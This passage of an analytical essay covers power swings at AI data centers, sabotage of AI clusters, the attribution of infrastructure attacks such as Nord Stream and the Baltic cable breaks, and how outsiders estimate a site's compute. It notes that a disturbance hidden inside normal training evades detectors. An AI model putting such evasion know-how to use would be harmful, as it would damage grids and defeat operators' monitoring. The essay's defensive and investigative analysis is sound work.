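Energy storage can absorb the difference between what the chips draw and what the grid supplies. Covering a 50-megawatt gap for ten seconds takes about 140 kilowatt-hours, roughly what two electric car batteries hold, but it would take a few hundred of those batteries to deliver 50 megawatts. Smoothing needs storage that can deliver high power and survive constant use. Capacitors and flywheels hold less energy than batteries but tolerate many more cycles, so they suit the fastest changes.

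A backup battery should be kept full for outages, but smoothing power swings requires room to charge as well as discharge. An operator that uses one battery for both has to reserve part of it for each, or the site may have less backup than the operator expects.

Some operators keep power draw steady by having software run dummy calculations when the chips would otherwise pause. Suppose 100,000 chips spend a quarter of their time 500 watts below their peak. Filling those gaps would raise the site's average demand by 12.5 megawatts and cost about $6.6 million a year at $60 per megawatt-hour. That is cheap if it saves a turbine, but a site short of grid capacity may not have 12.5 megawatts to spare, and critics object to the waste.

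Chip firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, can do a similar job by making a chip's power draw rise and fall more gradually. Ji and colleagues note that Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia have worked together on software, chip-level smoothing and energy storage in the racks. Firmware has an advantage against sabotage because anyone who controls a training job can switch off its dummy calculations, but an operator can keep the firmware settings out of that person's reach.

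There are few measurements of how well these methods work at large sites. Ji and colleagues found that ordinary server power supplies already absorbed much of the fastest variation on their small test grid. The backup power unit also filtered some of it but amplified some slower variation, so adding equipment doesn't always make the supply smoother. Developers can now check their designs at a US government test site in Colorado, which has both AI chips and generators. Testing a complete power system there would be more informative than testing each part separately.

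Power-aware scheduling reduces swings by controlling when and where jobs run. An operator can start large jobs gradually and avoid stopping several at once. If it divides 100,000 chips among four unrelated jobs of equal size, the combined swing will typically be about half that of one job using all the chips, because the four jobs' swings rarely coincide. A developer that needs every chip for one training run can't divide them this way. Schedulers also tend to run each job on chips that are close together so that they can communicate quickly, which concentrates the job's swing in one part of the site's electrical system.

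*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* argues that a site combining these methods could help the grid absorb more renewable power without changing its computing service. That seems plausible for flexible jobs, but a training run whose chips work in lockstep is less flexible.

### Rules for staying connected

Ride-through rules, which require a site to stay connected during brief voltage or frequency disturbances, would address the kind of mass disconnection seen in Virginia. Batteries can support the computers during a dip, as long as the site keeps drawing power from the grid or returns to it quickly and gradually. The operator accepts slightly more exposure to poor voltage in exchange for a steadier grid.

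Song and colleagues compared nine grid operators and found that five had ride-through requirements for large loads: the operators in Texas, Alberta, Denmark and France, plus TenneT, which covers the Netherlands and part of Germany. Ireland's operator was still planning or discussing such requirements. PJM had none, even though it serves the largest concentration of data centers in the comparison.

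That may soon change. PJM began reviewing its standards after the July 2026 event, and in November PJM and NERC sent proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* reports that FERC had already approved a PJM registry of sites that use 50 megawatts or more in October. The registry will help PJM judge which sites could disconnect together, but it doesn't require any of them to stay connected.

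Ride-through rules would also help against sabotage. If data centers stay on the grid through an ordinary line fault, someone who damages a line will find it harder to set off a much larger disturbance. The rules don't deal with swings that start inside a cluster, so operators need smoothing as well.

### Comparing computing and electrical records

Ordinary training already seems to crack turbines and wear out batteries, so a developer whose turbine cracks has no obvious reason to suspect sabotage. Damage from a deliberate power swing could be mistaken for the result of a design fault, and investigators who examined only the broken turbine might never learn the real cause.

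The computing records show which job was running on which chips, when it changed and whose account made the change. The electrical records show how voltage and current moved. Comparing the two can reveal where a disturbance began. If someone altered a job at 2:05 and violent swings started as soon as the new version ran, the developer needs to explain the change. If the voltage fell before the chips changed their activity, the cause probably lay outside the computing. The clocks used for both sets of records must agree closely, because the important events may be less than a second apart.

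Routine monitoring may miss the evidence because many data center tools report averages, which smooth out fast changes. When Ji and colleagues tested several ways of detecting their attack, the usual data worked poorly, and sensors that picked up signals directly from the power equipment worked much better. A disturbance hidden inside normal training was also harder to detect than one from a program written to cause one. Operators of large clusters should therefore keep detailed electrical recordings, at least for the period around any unexplained failure.

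Outside records can help check the operator's own, which an insider might have altered. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) reports that independent sensors across the eastern US grid detected the July 2026 event. Those sensors would be less useful for a 50-megawatt swing, which is tiny compared with the whole grid, so the best outside record of a smaller event is probably the utility's meter at the site's substation.

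Even a perfect match between the records shows only that the computing caused the swing. A researcher testing a new training method could cause the same swing by mistake, so the developer still has to find out who changed the job and why.

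## Telling sabotage from accident, and finding who did it

Matching computing and electrical records can show where a power swing began. But after any suspicious failure, investigators also have to establish whether someone caused it on purpose, who carried it out, who ordered it, and whether the victim can show this in public. Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. For example, a cut fence may show that a transformer fire was arson without giving any clue to who set it, and a jury may convict the arsonist without hearing who paid for the attack.

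Investigators judge whether damage was deliberate mostly from physical remains and machine records, such as the pattern of burning, the condition of the insulation and the readings just before the failure. To find the culprit, they use door records, camera footage, phone data or DNA. After a network intrusion, they study the servers and code the intruder used. Whoever gave the order was probably never near the site, so the evidence against them consists of payments, messages, travel and the testimony of people who took part. Intelligence services hold much of that material, and publishing it can expose an informant or a tapped line, so a government may be sure who ordered an attack but unable to prove it to anyone else.

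Claims of responsibility are easy to invent, so a claim like the Vulkangruppe's after the Berlin power cut of January 2026 helps investigators only if it contains details that an outsider couldn't know.

### How much proof is enough

The amount of proof needed depends on who is asking and what they will do with the answer.

| Setting | What someone has to establish | Usual standard |
|---|---|---|
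| Intelligence assessment | The most probable explanation, including who gave the order | No fixed threshold. Analysts give a probability and their confidence in it |
| Criminal trial | That a particular person committed an offence with the required state of mind | Beyond reasonable doubt, or the national equivalent |
| Insurance claim | That the policy covers the loss, or that an exclusion applies | More likely than not, in American and English courts |
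| State responsibility | That the act was the state's own, or that the state failed in a duty of its own | No single threshold. Judges want stronger proof for graver charges |

US intelligence analysts use "likely" for probabilities of 55 to 80% and "almost certain" for 95% or more. They rate their confidence separately, because an 80% estimate from one informant deserves less trust than one from several independent sources. A government can act on a "likely" judgment that would be too weak for a criminal conviction.

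If an insurance policy covers both accidental fire and arson, the operator gets paid either way and may not want to spend months investigating the cause. The cause matters much more when the policy excludes acts of war, since the insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that insurers couldn't use such an exclusion to avoid paying the drug company Merck for damage from the NotPetya malware, even though the US government had publicly blamed the Russian military for it. Insurers have since written exclusions for state-backed cyberattacks, so who bears the loss can now depend on a finding about who ordered the attack.

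Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as its army and intelligence services. It is also responsible for the acts of people who follow its instructions or are under its direction or control. Money and encouragement aren't enough by themselves. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to attribute the Nicaraguan contras' acts to the United States, even though the United States had financed, trained and equipped them. A state that works through a loosely controlled proxy can therefore escape legal responsibility for the proxy's acts even when its support is public knowledge.

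The International Court of Justice has rejected fairly strong circumstantial evidence. After a mine damaged an American frigate in the Persian Gulf in 1988, the US Navy found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched those on Iranian mines. In 2003 the court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". But in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, it held Albania responsible after mines struck two British warships in Albanian waters, even though it never established who had laid them. It ruled that Albania must have known about the mines and hadn't warned anyone. A victim of sabotage may likewise find it easier to show that a government knowingly let saboteurs use its territory than that it sent them.

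### Weighing a clue against the base rate

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a clue with what investigators knew before they found it. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of sabotage after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the clue if the event was sabotage, divided by the probability of finding it if the event was an accident.

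Suppose that ordinary causes produce 20 failures for each one that sabotage produces. Before any investigation, the odds of sabotage are 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. Investigators then find an unlocked gate. People forget to lock gates, so this clue might be only four times as likely if the cause was sabotage. The odds rise to 4 to 20, or about 17%. If investigators instead find a cut fence and traces of fuel where nobody keeps any, that evidence might be 100 times as likely if the cause was sabotage. The odds would then be 100 to 20, or about 83%.

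Even with the stronger clue, there is still a one-in-six chance that the cause was an accident. Starting from the same odds, investigators would need a likelihood ratio of 380 to be 95% sure of sabotage and nearly 2,000 to be 99% sure.

Accidents seem to be getting more frequent. In October 2026 the trade publication DCD reported, in *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*, that the Energy Incident Register showed increasing faults. If the number of accidents doubles while sabotage stays as rare as before, the same clues justify much less suspicion:

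| Accidents for each act of sabotage | Before any clue | After a clue 4 times likelier under sabotage | After a clue 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 17% | 83% |
| 40 | 2% | 9% | 71% |

The ratio of 20 to 1 is only an illustration, because nobody has a reliable count of sabotage at data centers. A doubling of incidents doesn't mean each site is twice as likely to fail, since the industry has grown quickly since 2024. If sabotage had doubled too, the odds would be unchanged. Some of the recorded accidents may be sabotage that nobody recognised. Still, a saboteur who wants to go unnoticed benefits when hurriedly built sites often break down on their own.

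Three independent clues that are each four times likelier under sabotage than under accident have a combined likelihood ratio of 64, which would turn starting odds of 1 to 20 into a probability of 76%. But an unlocked gate, a disabled camera and a silenced alarm may all have the same innocent cause, such as a contractor who was working there that day, and investigators who treated them as independent would then greatly overstate the probability of sabotage. A rival state's wish to slow the project existed before the incident, so it belongs in the starting odds, and counting it again as a clue would also inflate the result.

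Finding no signs of tampering can also be informative. If a laboratory test detects such signs in 80% of sabotaged transformers and never gives a false alarm, a negative result cuts the odds of sabotage to a fifth, from 1:20 to 1:100. A good disguise weakens this reasoning because it is meant to leave only evidence that an accident would also leave, which keeps the likelihood ratio close to one.

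A run of failures is harder to attribute to chance than a single one. Suppose a company has 50 transformers and each catches fire once in 100 years on average. If the fires are independent, the chance of three or more in a given month is about one in 86,000. But accidents can share a cause, so a run of fires doesn't make sabotage almost certain. Transformers from one manufacturer may all have the same defect, or a heatwave may overload them all. Investigators should compare sabotage with the most plausible shared cause, not just with coincidence.

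### Keeping the evidence

The operator of a Polish heat and power plant that heats about 50,000 people's homes at first mistook an attack for an accident. On the morning of 29 December 2025, intruders shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at the plant. Maintenance was under way, so the operator assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake and notified the authorities only for information. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, suspected an attack because it knew of similar events elsewhere. After more than three months of work, it confirmed the attack in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

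Staff had already reset the affected controllers to their factory settings, which shortened the outage but erased the logs, and the manufacturer confirmed that nobody could recover them. Investigators reconstructed the event partly by matching timestamps in the plant's surviving records with those in outside records. CERT Polska therefore urges operators to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. A national team that hears about several failures on the same day can have much more reason to suspect sabotage than staff who know only about the one at their own plant.

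An AI cluster's operator can prepare for the same problem. It should timestamp door records, maintenance orders, control commands, alarms and video using synchronized clocks, and immediately copy them to storage that the site's staff can't alter. Supply and maintenance records are worth keeping for the life of the equipment, because if someone tampered with a component before delivery, the relevant paperwork may be years old when the component fails.

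After a failure, the repair crew wants to restart the equipment, but investigators want to leave it alone. At a site whose computing is worth $10 million a day, two hours spent copying a controller's memory would cost about $830,000. It is much cheaper to keep a spare controller, install it straight away and store the original untouched. Staff can't do this with every device, so the operator should decide beforehand which ones are most likely to hold useful evidence. Safety still comes first, and nobody should leave a pump stopped to preserve its logs.

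Tamper-evident seals show whether someone has opened a cabinet since the last inspection. Each seal has a unique number or pattern, which one person records and another later checks. If the seal was intact on Monday and broken on Friday, investigators have only four days of visitors to examine. Seals don't stop anyone, and a skilled intruder may be able to replace one convincingly. They also reveal little about an insider whose job includes opening the cabinet. But they are cheap, and having to defeat one gives an attacker another chance to make a mistake.

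Failed parts can settle questions that records can't, so the operator should photograph the wreckage before anyone clears it and store the parts with a written record of everyone who handles them. Contracts need to allow for this, because the manufacturer may expect the failed unit back and the utility may want to sell it for scrap. Earlier measurements help investigators interpret the remains. For example, engineers routinely test transformer oil for dissolved gases, which deteriorating insulation produces. Gas levels that had risen over several months would make an accident much more believable, while normal results a week before the fire would make wear a weaker explanation.

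Almost everyone involved has a financial interest in what an investigation concludes. A manufacturer facing a warranty claim would prefer a finding of sabotage to one of a design fault, and an operator that had skipped maintenance would also prefer sabotage to be the cause. An insurer might prefer to blame a foreign state if the policy excludes state attacks. Air accident investigations are a good model, because manufacturers and airlines supply technical knowledge but an independent body writes the conclusions. Operators could appoint independent investigators in advance, since the parties could dispute the choice if it were made after a fire.

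The utility and the cluster's operator should also agree in advance to exchange records. A fault on one side of the substation often leaves its clearest traces on the other, and many systems overwrite detailed recordings within days. A contract could require both companies to preserve their data within an hour of a serious event and to give the investigators identical copies. The developer may worry about revealing when it trains its models, but it can limit the exchange to the period around the failure.

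### Nord Stream, the Baltic cables and Poland

Recent attacks on European infrastructure show how far investigators get in practice. The table gives the position in early November 2026.

| Event | Deliberate? | Who carried it out? | Who ordered it? | Public proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Stream pipelines, September 2022 | Yes | Seven Ukrainian suspects, of whom one is on trial and denies it | German prosecutors blame Ukrainian state agencies, and Kyiv denies it | A trial that should run until February |
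| *Eagle S*, December 2024 | Disputed | The ship's officers are known, but their guilt is undecided | No public evidence of an order | No trial yet on the substance of the charges |
| *Fitburg*, December 2025 | Yes, according to the first court | The captain and the bosun, who deny it | No public evidence of an order | Convictions that aren't final |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Yes | Investigators name two different groups | Both groups have reported links to Russian intelligence | Technical reports, but no trial |

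The Nord Stream explosions destroyed three of the four pipelines built to carry Russian gas to Germany under the Baltic Sea. Hardly anyone doubted that the attack was deliberate, but it took four years to bring a suspect to trial. Western suspicion first fell on Moscow, partly because of reported Russian naval movements, and Vladimir Putin blamed the Americans and the British, according to DCNews' *Fost ofițer ucrainean, acuzat de aruncarea în aer a conductelor Nord Stream*. Sweden closed its investigation in February 2024 for lack of jurisdiction and Denmark soon closed its own, as Babel's *“Nord Stream” sabotage* recounts. German investigators continued and focused on a group that had rented a yacht in Rostock. They said samples from the boat contained traces of underwater explosives.

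In December 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice found it highly probable that the Nord Stream saboteurs had acted for a foreign state. The Bulgarian outlet Evrokom, citing Der Spiegel, reported that the context pointed to Ukraine. The court was deciding whether to keep the suspect Serhii Kuznetsov in custody, which under German law requires strong suspicion but not proof of guilt. His trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Germany puts Ukrainian on trial over Nord Stream sabotage*. His lawyers argue that four years of investigation have produced only circumstantial evidence.

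It is less clear who gave the order. Babel cites a Wall Street Journal account in which President Zelensky allegedly approved the plan and then cancelled it, but his army chief went ahead anyway. Zelensky denies that Ukraine was involved in the explosions. If the account were true, even someone who had seen all the evidence could not give a simple answer about who gave the order.

A state that disowns a covert operation may weaken the legal defence of the people who carried it out, and Ukraine's denial may have hurt the accused in this way. International law can protect soldiers from prosecution abroad for official acts, and Kuznetsov's lawyers claimed this protection, called functional immunity. An Italian court still allowed his extradition, partly because no Ukrainian authority had recognised the attack as a military operation (Bulin, *“Nord Stream” sabotage*). A Polish court had refused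 to extradite a second suspect on the same facts because it saw the attack as part of Ukraine's struggle against Russian aggression. The German court later rejected immunity on other grounds, including the pipelines' mainly civilian purpose.

Investigators usually know which ship damaged a cable in the Baltic, but argue about whether the crew meant to do it. On 25 December 2024 the tanker *Eagle S* dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometers and damaged five cables between Finland and Estonia. Many politicians and experts suspected Russian sabotage, but Helsinki District Court's *District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (2025) notes that prosecutors never alleged that the officers had cut the cables on purpose, only that they had knowingly neglected their duties on a badly maintained ship. The Moscow Times' *Finland Dismisses Case Over Baltic Cable Cuts* (2025)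 adds that the trial didn't discuss possible Russian responsibility.

The district court dismissed the case in October 2025. It found that the mechanism securing the anchor had failed and treated the damage as an "incident of navigation". Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the accused's home country may prosecute such an incident when it happens outside territorial waters. The Helsinki Court of Appeal mostly overturned the dismissal on 27 August 2026, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) explains. The court accepted that the anchor might have dropped by accident. But after the first cable broke, Finnish authorities contacted the ship, and the crew falsely told them that the anchors were secure. The ship continued and damaged four more cables. The court ruled that this conduct was no longer an incident of navigation and that Finland could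 try it.

The cable's owners may still get nothing. They want about €105 million from three officers who have since left Finland, according to Martin (2026) in *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*. The officers and the shipping company have asked the Supreme Court for permission to appeal, the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua reported in October. Poor evidence also makes the case harder. The ship's voyage recorder wasn't working, and the court heard allegations that the manager had told the captain to destroy communications, according to The Maritime Executive's *Helsinki Court Dismisses Charges in Case of Cable Damage* (2025).

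A second Finnish case has gone further. On 5 November 2026 the Helsinki District Court convicted the captain and bosun of the cargo ship *Fitburg* of deliberately damaging two telecommunications cables on 31 December 2025. It sentenced them to three and a half years and nearly three years in prison. PortNews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain and Azerbaijani bosun for Baltic cable damage* sets out the evidence. The crew had raised the anchor before leaving St Petersburg and its securing mechanism worked, but the anchor went down again before the ship left Russian waters. The ship dragged it for about 130 kilometers, including some two hours after the authorities first made contact. The judges rejected the defence's claims that a technical fault was to blame and that the crew hadn't known, according to Mediafax's *Un căpitan rus, condamnat la închisoare*.

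A broken securing mechanism for the anchor made an accident believable on the *Eagle S*, but an accident was much less believable on the *Fitburg*, where the mechanism worked. In both cases the judges also gave weight to what the crew did after a warning, when ignorance became a weaker excuse. The same test could help at an AI cluster, where an engineer who gives false answers while the damage spreads looks more suspicious than one who reports an error at once.

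The *Fitburg* ruling is Finland's first conviction for sabotaging undersea cables, according to Blueconomy's *Finlandia, prima condanna per sabotaggio di cavi sottomarini*, and the captain plans to appeal. It is important because it shows that a court can find intent without a confession. It doesn't show that the Russian government was involved, since a crew can act deliberately without state orders.

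Intelligence services have mostly judged the wider series of cable breaks to be accidental. In January 2025, a Washington Post story in The Spokesman-Review reported that American and European services had found no sign of intent or Russian direction in the cases up to then. Their evidence included intercepted communications, and officials blamed inexperienced crews on poorly maintained ships. DCD notes that one European official said there was evidence to the contrary, but nobody would describe it. Governments later became more confident that the breaks were accidental, according to The Record's *European officials increasingly certain Baltic Sea cable breaks are accidental, not sabotage*. These assessments are informative because the services had secret material and some of their governments were inclined to suspect Russia. But outsiders can't check them, and the *Fitburg* convictions show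 that a general pattern of accidents doesn't establish that any particular break was accidental.

In Poland, by contrast, nobody disputes that the damage was deliberate. Besides the plant that first suspected a contractor, the attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large heat and power plant with almost half a million customers, but consumers didn't lose electricity or heat. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) appeared only a month after the attacks and pointed to a hacking group that security companies call Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The FBI has connected the group to a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), according to Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency*.

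Two security companies, ESET and Dragos, attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a different group than CERT Polska did, The Hacker News reported. ESET named Sandworm, which Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, the GRU. The investigators disagreed mainly because they gave weight to different evidence. CERT Polska relied on the servers and routers that the attackers used, which overlapped heavily with Static Tundra's, while ESET concentrated on the destructive software. CERT Polska also found similarities to Sandworm's older tools but considered them too general to be decisive, and it couldn't rule out that Sandworm had taken part. Both kinds of evidence can mislead, because groups may share servers or copy one another's code.

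One of the destructive programs has no distinctive features that investigators could compare with other code. CERT Polska thinks a large language model probably wrote most of it. If attackers increasingly use AI to write their tools, programming style will become less useful for identifying them.

The dispute matters more for intelligence than for state responsibility. Suppose an analyst gives a 60% probability to the FSB's group, 35% to the GRU's and 5% to someone else. She can't name the group with much confidence, but she can be 95% sure that a Russian state service was responsible. Investigators of a fire at an AI cluster might similarly become fairly sure which country was responsible before they could identify a single person.

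### Attribution by degrees

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan describe attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty at three levels, rather than a problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Technical specialists work out how the attack happened, analysts combine their findings with other information to explain what the attack was, and political leaders judge who was responsible and why. Attribution improves with better skills, more time, attackers' mistakes and a willingness to commit resources. That willingness depends on the political stakes, so a government won't devote the same effort to every failure, and it will risk exposing a secret source only for a case that matters enough.

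The recent cases fit this account quite well. German prosecutors persisted for four years with a case that embarrassed an ally. Seizing and investigating the *Eagle S* cost the Finnish police about €1.39 million, most of it for overtime during the Christmas holidays, according to ERR's *Eagle S-i hõivamise operatsioon läks Soomele maksma 1,4 miljonit eurot*. That is just over 1% of the damages the cable's owners are claiming, but a government might not spend as much investigating a private company's lost training run.

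Other scholars doubt that proof matters so much, because covert action is often an open secret. In *Grey is the New Black* (2018), Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich argue that many covert operations were never plausibly deniable, and that states can benefit when others suspect them. The victim may also prefer silence. Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) describes how American leaders knew that Soviet pilots were fighting in the Korean War but kept quiet because publicity would have increased the pressure to escalate. On this view, governments usually know who attacked them and mainly have to decide whether to say so.

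This is a good objection to anyone who expects a courtroom standard of proof before a government reacts, but it is less convincing when the damage looks like an accident. After the Nord Stream explosions, much of the early suspicion fell on Russia, yet the only trial so far is of a Ukrainian. In the Baltic, many people were sure of a Russian campaign while intelligence services were finding evidence of bad seamanship. What passes for an open secret can be false, and the number of people who believe it isn't independent evidence if they all read the same headlines.

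### Making attacks attributable

Harris and Harris want attacks to be traceable, which is hardest to achieve when the attacker is a capable state. The national security professionals they interviewed described a very real possibility that a US lab gets close to superintelligence and China steals what it needs to catch up, then begins to sabotage the lab's further work. Harris and Harris write that China would probably conduct the sabotage in "an obfuscated or deniable way".

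Good records and seals could help a lot to establish whether an event at the site was deliberate. They could also help identify an intruder or a dishonest employee, and the fear of prison may deter people who plan to stay in the country. But to show that a foreign government ordered the sabotage, a victim normally needs intelligence that only a government can collect.

Court cases are also slow. The *Fitburg* convictions took ten months, even though the authorities had caught the ship and its crew. The first Nord Stream trial took four years to begin. If the victim's AI project is only a few months ahead of its rival's, the rival could overtake it well before a court names anyone. Intelligence assessments can come much sooner, as in Poland, but they are easier to dispute and may not convince other governments. Whether a threat to retaliate on such evidence would be credible depends on how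 well deterrence works when the culprit is uncertain.

Traceability may also change how attackers operate. If a site records everything that happens near its fence, a careful state could instead work through a supplier or a proxy, which would give investigators more steps to trace. The victim would still benefit if these routes are slower and less reliable, but while there could be fewer attacks to investigate, they could also be more ambiguous.

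Making sabotage attributable is therefore useful, but it protects less against a determined state than Harris and Harris need it to. An attack can stop a cluster for six months even if investigators trace it, so the operator also needs spare parts and other sites. The records are worth their modest cost even if they never help identify a spy, because they can also show that a fire was an accident. During a crisis between two nuclear powers, oil tests showing months of decaying insulation could keep one from blaming the other for the failure of a worn-out transformer.

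## What outsiders can observe about concentrated compute

After a failure, a cluster's operator can check its own records, but a rival government, a regulator or a worried neighbor has to start with evidence from outside the site. This evidence is good for locating large clusters and estimating how much power they could use, but poor for determining what they are computing.

### Images, permits, power, heat and chips

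| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction progress, the size of buildings, and the cooling and backup equipment outside them | Which chips are inside, and who uses them |
| Building and air-quality permits | Planned buildings, and the number and size of generators | Whether the company sticks to the plan |
| Grid connection filings | How much power a site has requested, and when | How much it will really use |
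| Power draw | How hard the site is working | Which job is running |
| Heat | Whether a building is operating | Whether the work is useful |
| Chip shipments | Roughly how many chips a company or country owns | Where the chips are |

Satellite images are particularly useful for checking companies' claims. On 21 April 2025, the builder of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that the steel was only nearing completion in August. The builder may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its original plan to open by September 2025 was clearly unrealistic.

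Ordinary satellite images are less useful once a building is finished, because little changes on the outside. Thermal images could help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 survey, notes that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company's images, with 3.5-meter pixels, can show a site starting up days or weeks before any public announcement. SatVu sells these images, so an independent test would be useful.

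Electricity companies can measure a site's power draw directly, but they rarely publish the readings. In May 2025, though, the Memphis utility announced that xAI's Colossus site was receiving 150 megawatts and that xAI had requested another 150. Detailed meter readings might also reveal the power swings typical of training, but the batteries and dummy calculations that protect generators from those swings would hide much of the pattern.

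Chip sales reveal more about who owns compute than about where it is. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips. Its more recent site database covers a much larger share of the world's AI compute.

### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

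Epoch AI finds candidate sites through news stories, company announcements, social media and satellite images. Analysts then look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how they get from the cooling equipment to an estimate of power:

computing power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

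total site power = computing power × peak overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from equipment other than the computers. The peak overhead is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to that of its computers. Epoch AI normally assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

Analysts counted seven cooling towers at one Google building and measured their fans, which gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document implied almost exactly the same figure. The cooling capacity must lie between the power of the computers and that of the whole site, so the computers in that building could use about 175 to 210 megawatts.

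Analysts estimate the number of chips by dividing the electrical power available for computing by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and other equipment. For many chips, this total is about 1.74 times the chip's own power. A site with 100 megawatts for computing and 1,000-watt chips would therefore hold about 57,000 chips. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, analysts infer it from what the company was buying at the time.

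The cooling estimate could in principle be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because the same cooling unit can remove more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had used the same data to adjust the model. Epoch AI's usual margin of error is wider, at a factor of 1.4.

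Misidentifying equipment can cause a large error in a power estimate. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Comparing several sources helps catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

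The database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably below 100 megawatts. Some large ones are also hard to assess, because Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how much an estimate of computing capacity can depend on small visual clues. Epoch AI relied partly on water vapor above the cooling towers, parked cars and colored blurs around the fans to judge whether buildings at this site in Inner Mongolia were operating. Spinning fans leave colored blurs because a satellite can record different colors at slightly different moments. In August 2026 one more building appeared to be operating, and the estimate for the site rose from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on the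 performance of Nvidia's H100 chip. The blurs are good evidence that the cooling was on, but they can't show how many racks were full, so Epoch AI used a reported occupancy rate of about 76%.

### What capacity doesn't reveal

Capacity sets an upper limit on what a site can train. A site with 81,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days could perform about 5.5×10²⁶ operations. An outsider can't tell whether the operator used all of them on one model, divided them among 20 experiments or used them to answer customers' questions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to find out how China uses its compute, the US government needs something like a know-your-customer rule, which requires suppliers to identify their customers.

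The model's quality is even harder to judge from outside. A developer can greatly improve its training method without changing how the building looks. A failed run may not be visible either, because the chips may use as much power as before until somebody notices that the model has stopped improving. A sudden drop in power is ambiguous, because a run may have crashed, finished early or paused for maintenance.

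### Judging whether a rival's project is a threat

A government worried about a rival's AI project has to establish whether the project will soon produce something dangerous. MAIM depends on governments getting this right. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) gives four reasons to doubt that they can.

Arnold argues that chips, computing and data centers are poor proxies for progress because new algorithms, architectures and ways of learning from data may matter as much. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek reported training the model underlying R1 on 2,048 chips, which would have needed only a few megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones.

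This is a serious objection to judging a project by its chips alone. But a developer with an efficient method can usually do more with a large cluster than a small one, so compute still helps identify which countries could be close to the frontier.

Progress might also be too fast for anyone to respond. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* defines a country's breakout time as the time it needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Rivals have to detect the advance, decide what to do and act within that time. New buildings give them plenty of warning, since those at Horinger took about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, but a breakthrough inside an existing building may give them none. According to the paper, countries could lengthen breakout times by dismantling some of their AI infrastructure, though neither the United States nor China would readily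 give up capacity.

Arnold's third concern is decentralized development. He counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, many with several sites, and doubts that intelligence services could track them all. A gigawatt of computing could in theory be split across 100 sites of 10 megawatts each, all near the limit of what satellites reliably detect. But the largest sites are now growing quickly, which makes this problem less pressing for the biggest training runs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM, expect AI-assisted verification to help if development becomes less centralized. Arnold objects that these tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

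Spying can itself cause the escalation it is supposed to prevent. A spy monitoring a rival's progress can also steal the secrets needed to catch up. A victim who discovers an intruder may not know whether the intruder meant to watch, steal or prepare for sabotage. Each side has an incentive to spread false information that makes its own project look less advanced.

Monitoring that countries agree to would reduce this danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points to the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory. But such an agreement requires a lot of cooperation, and part of MAIM's appeal is that it might work with very little.

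### A false alarm and a missed advance

A false positive occurs when a country perceives a threat that isn't there. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, but China is preparing a nationwide cloud service. The United States then activates its sabotage plans, and China retaliates.

Some invented numbers show how easily this could happen. Suppose analysts initially put the chance of a dangerous project at 5%. They would expect to see such a stockpile in 90% of cases where the project existed, and in 30% of cases where it didn't. After seeing the stockpile, they should put the chance at

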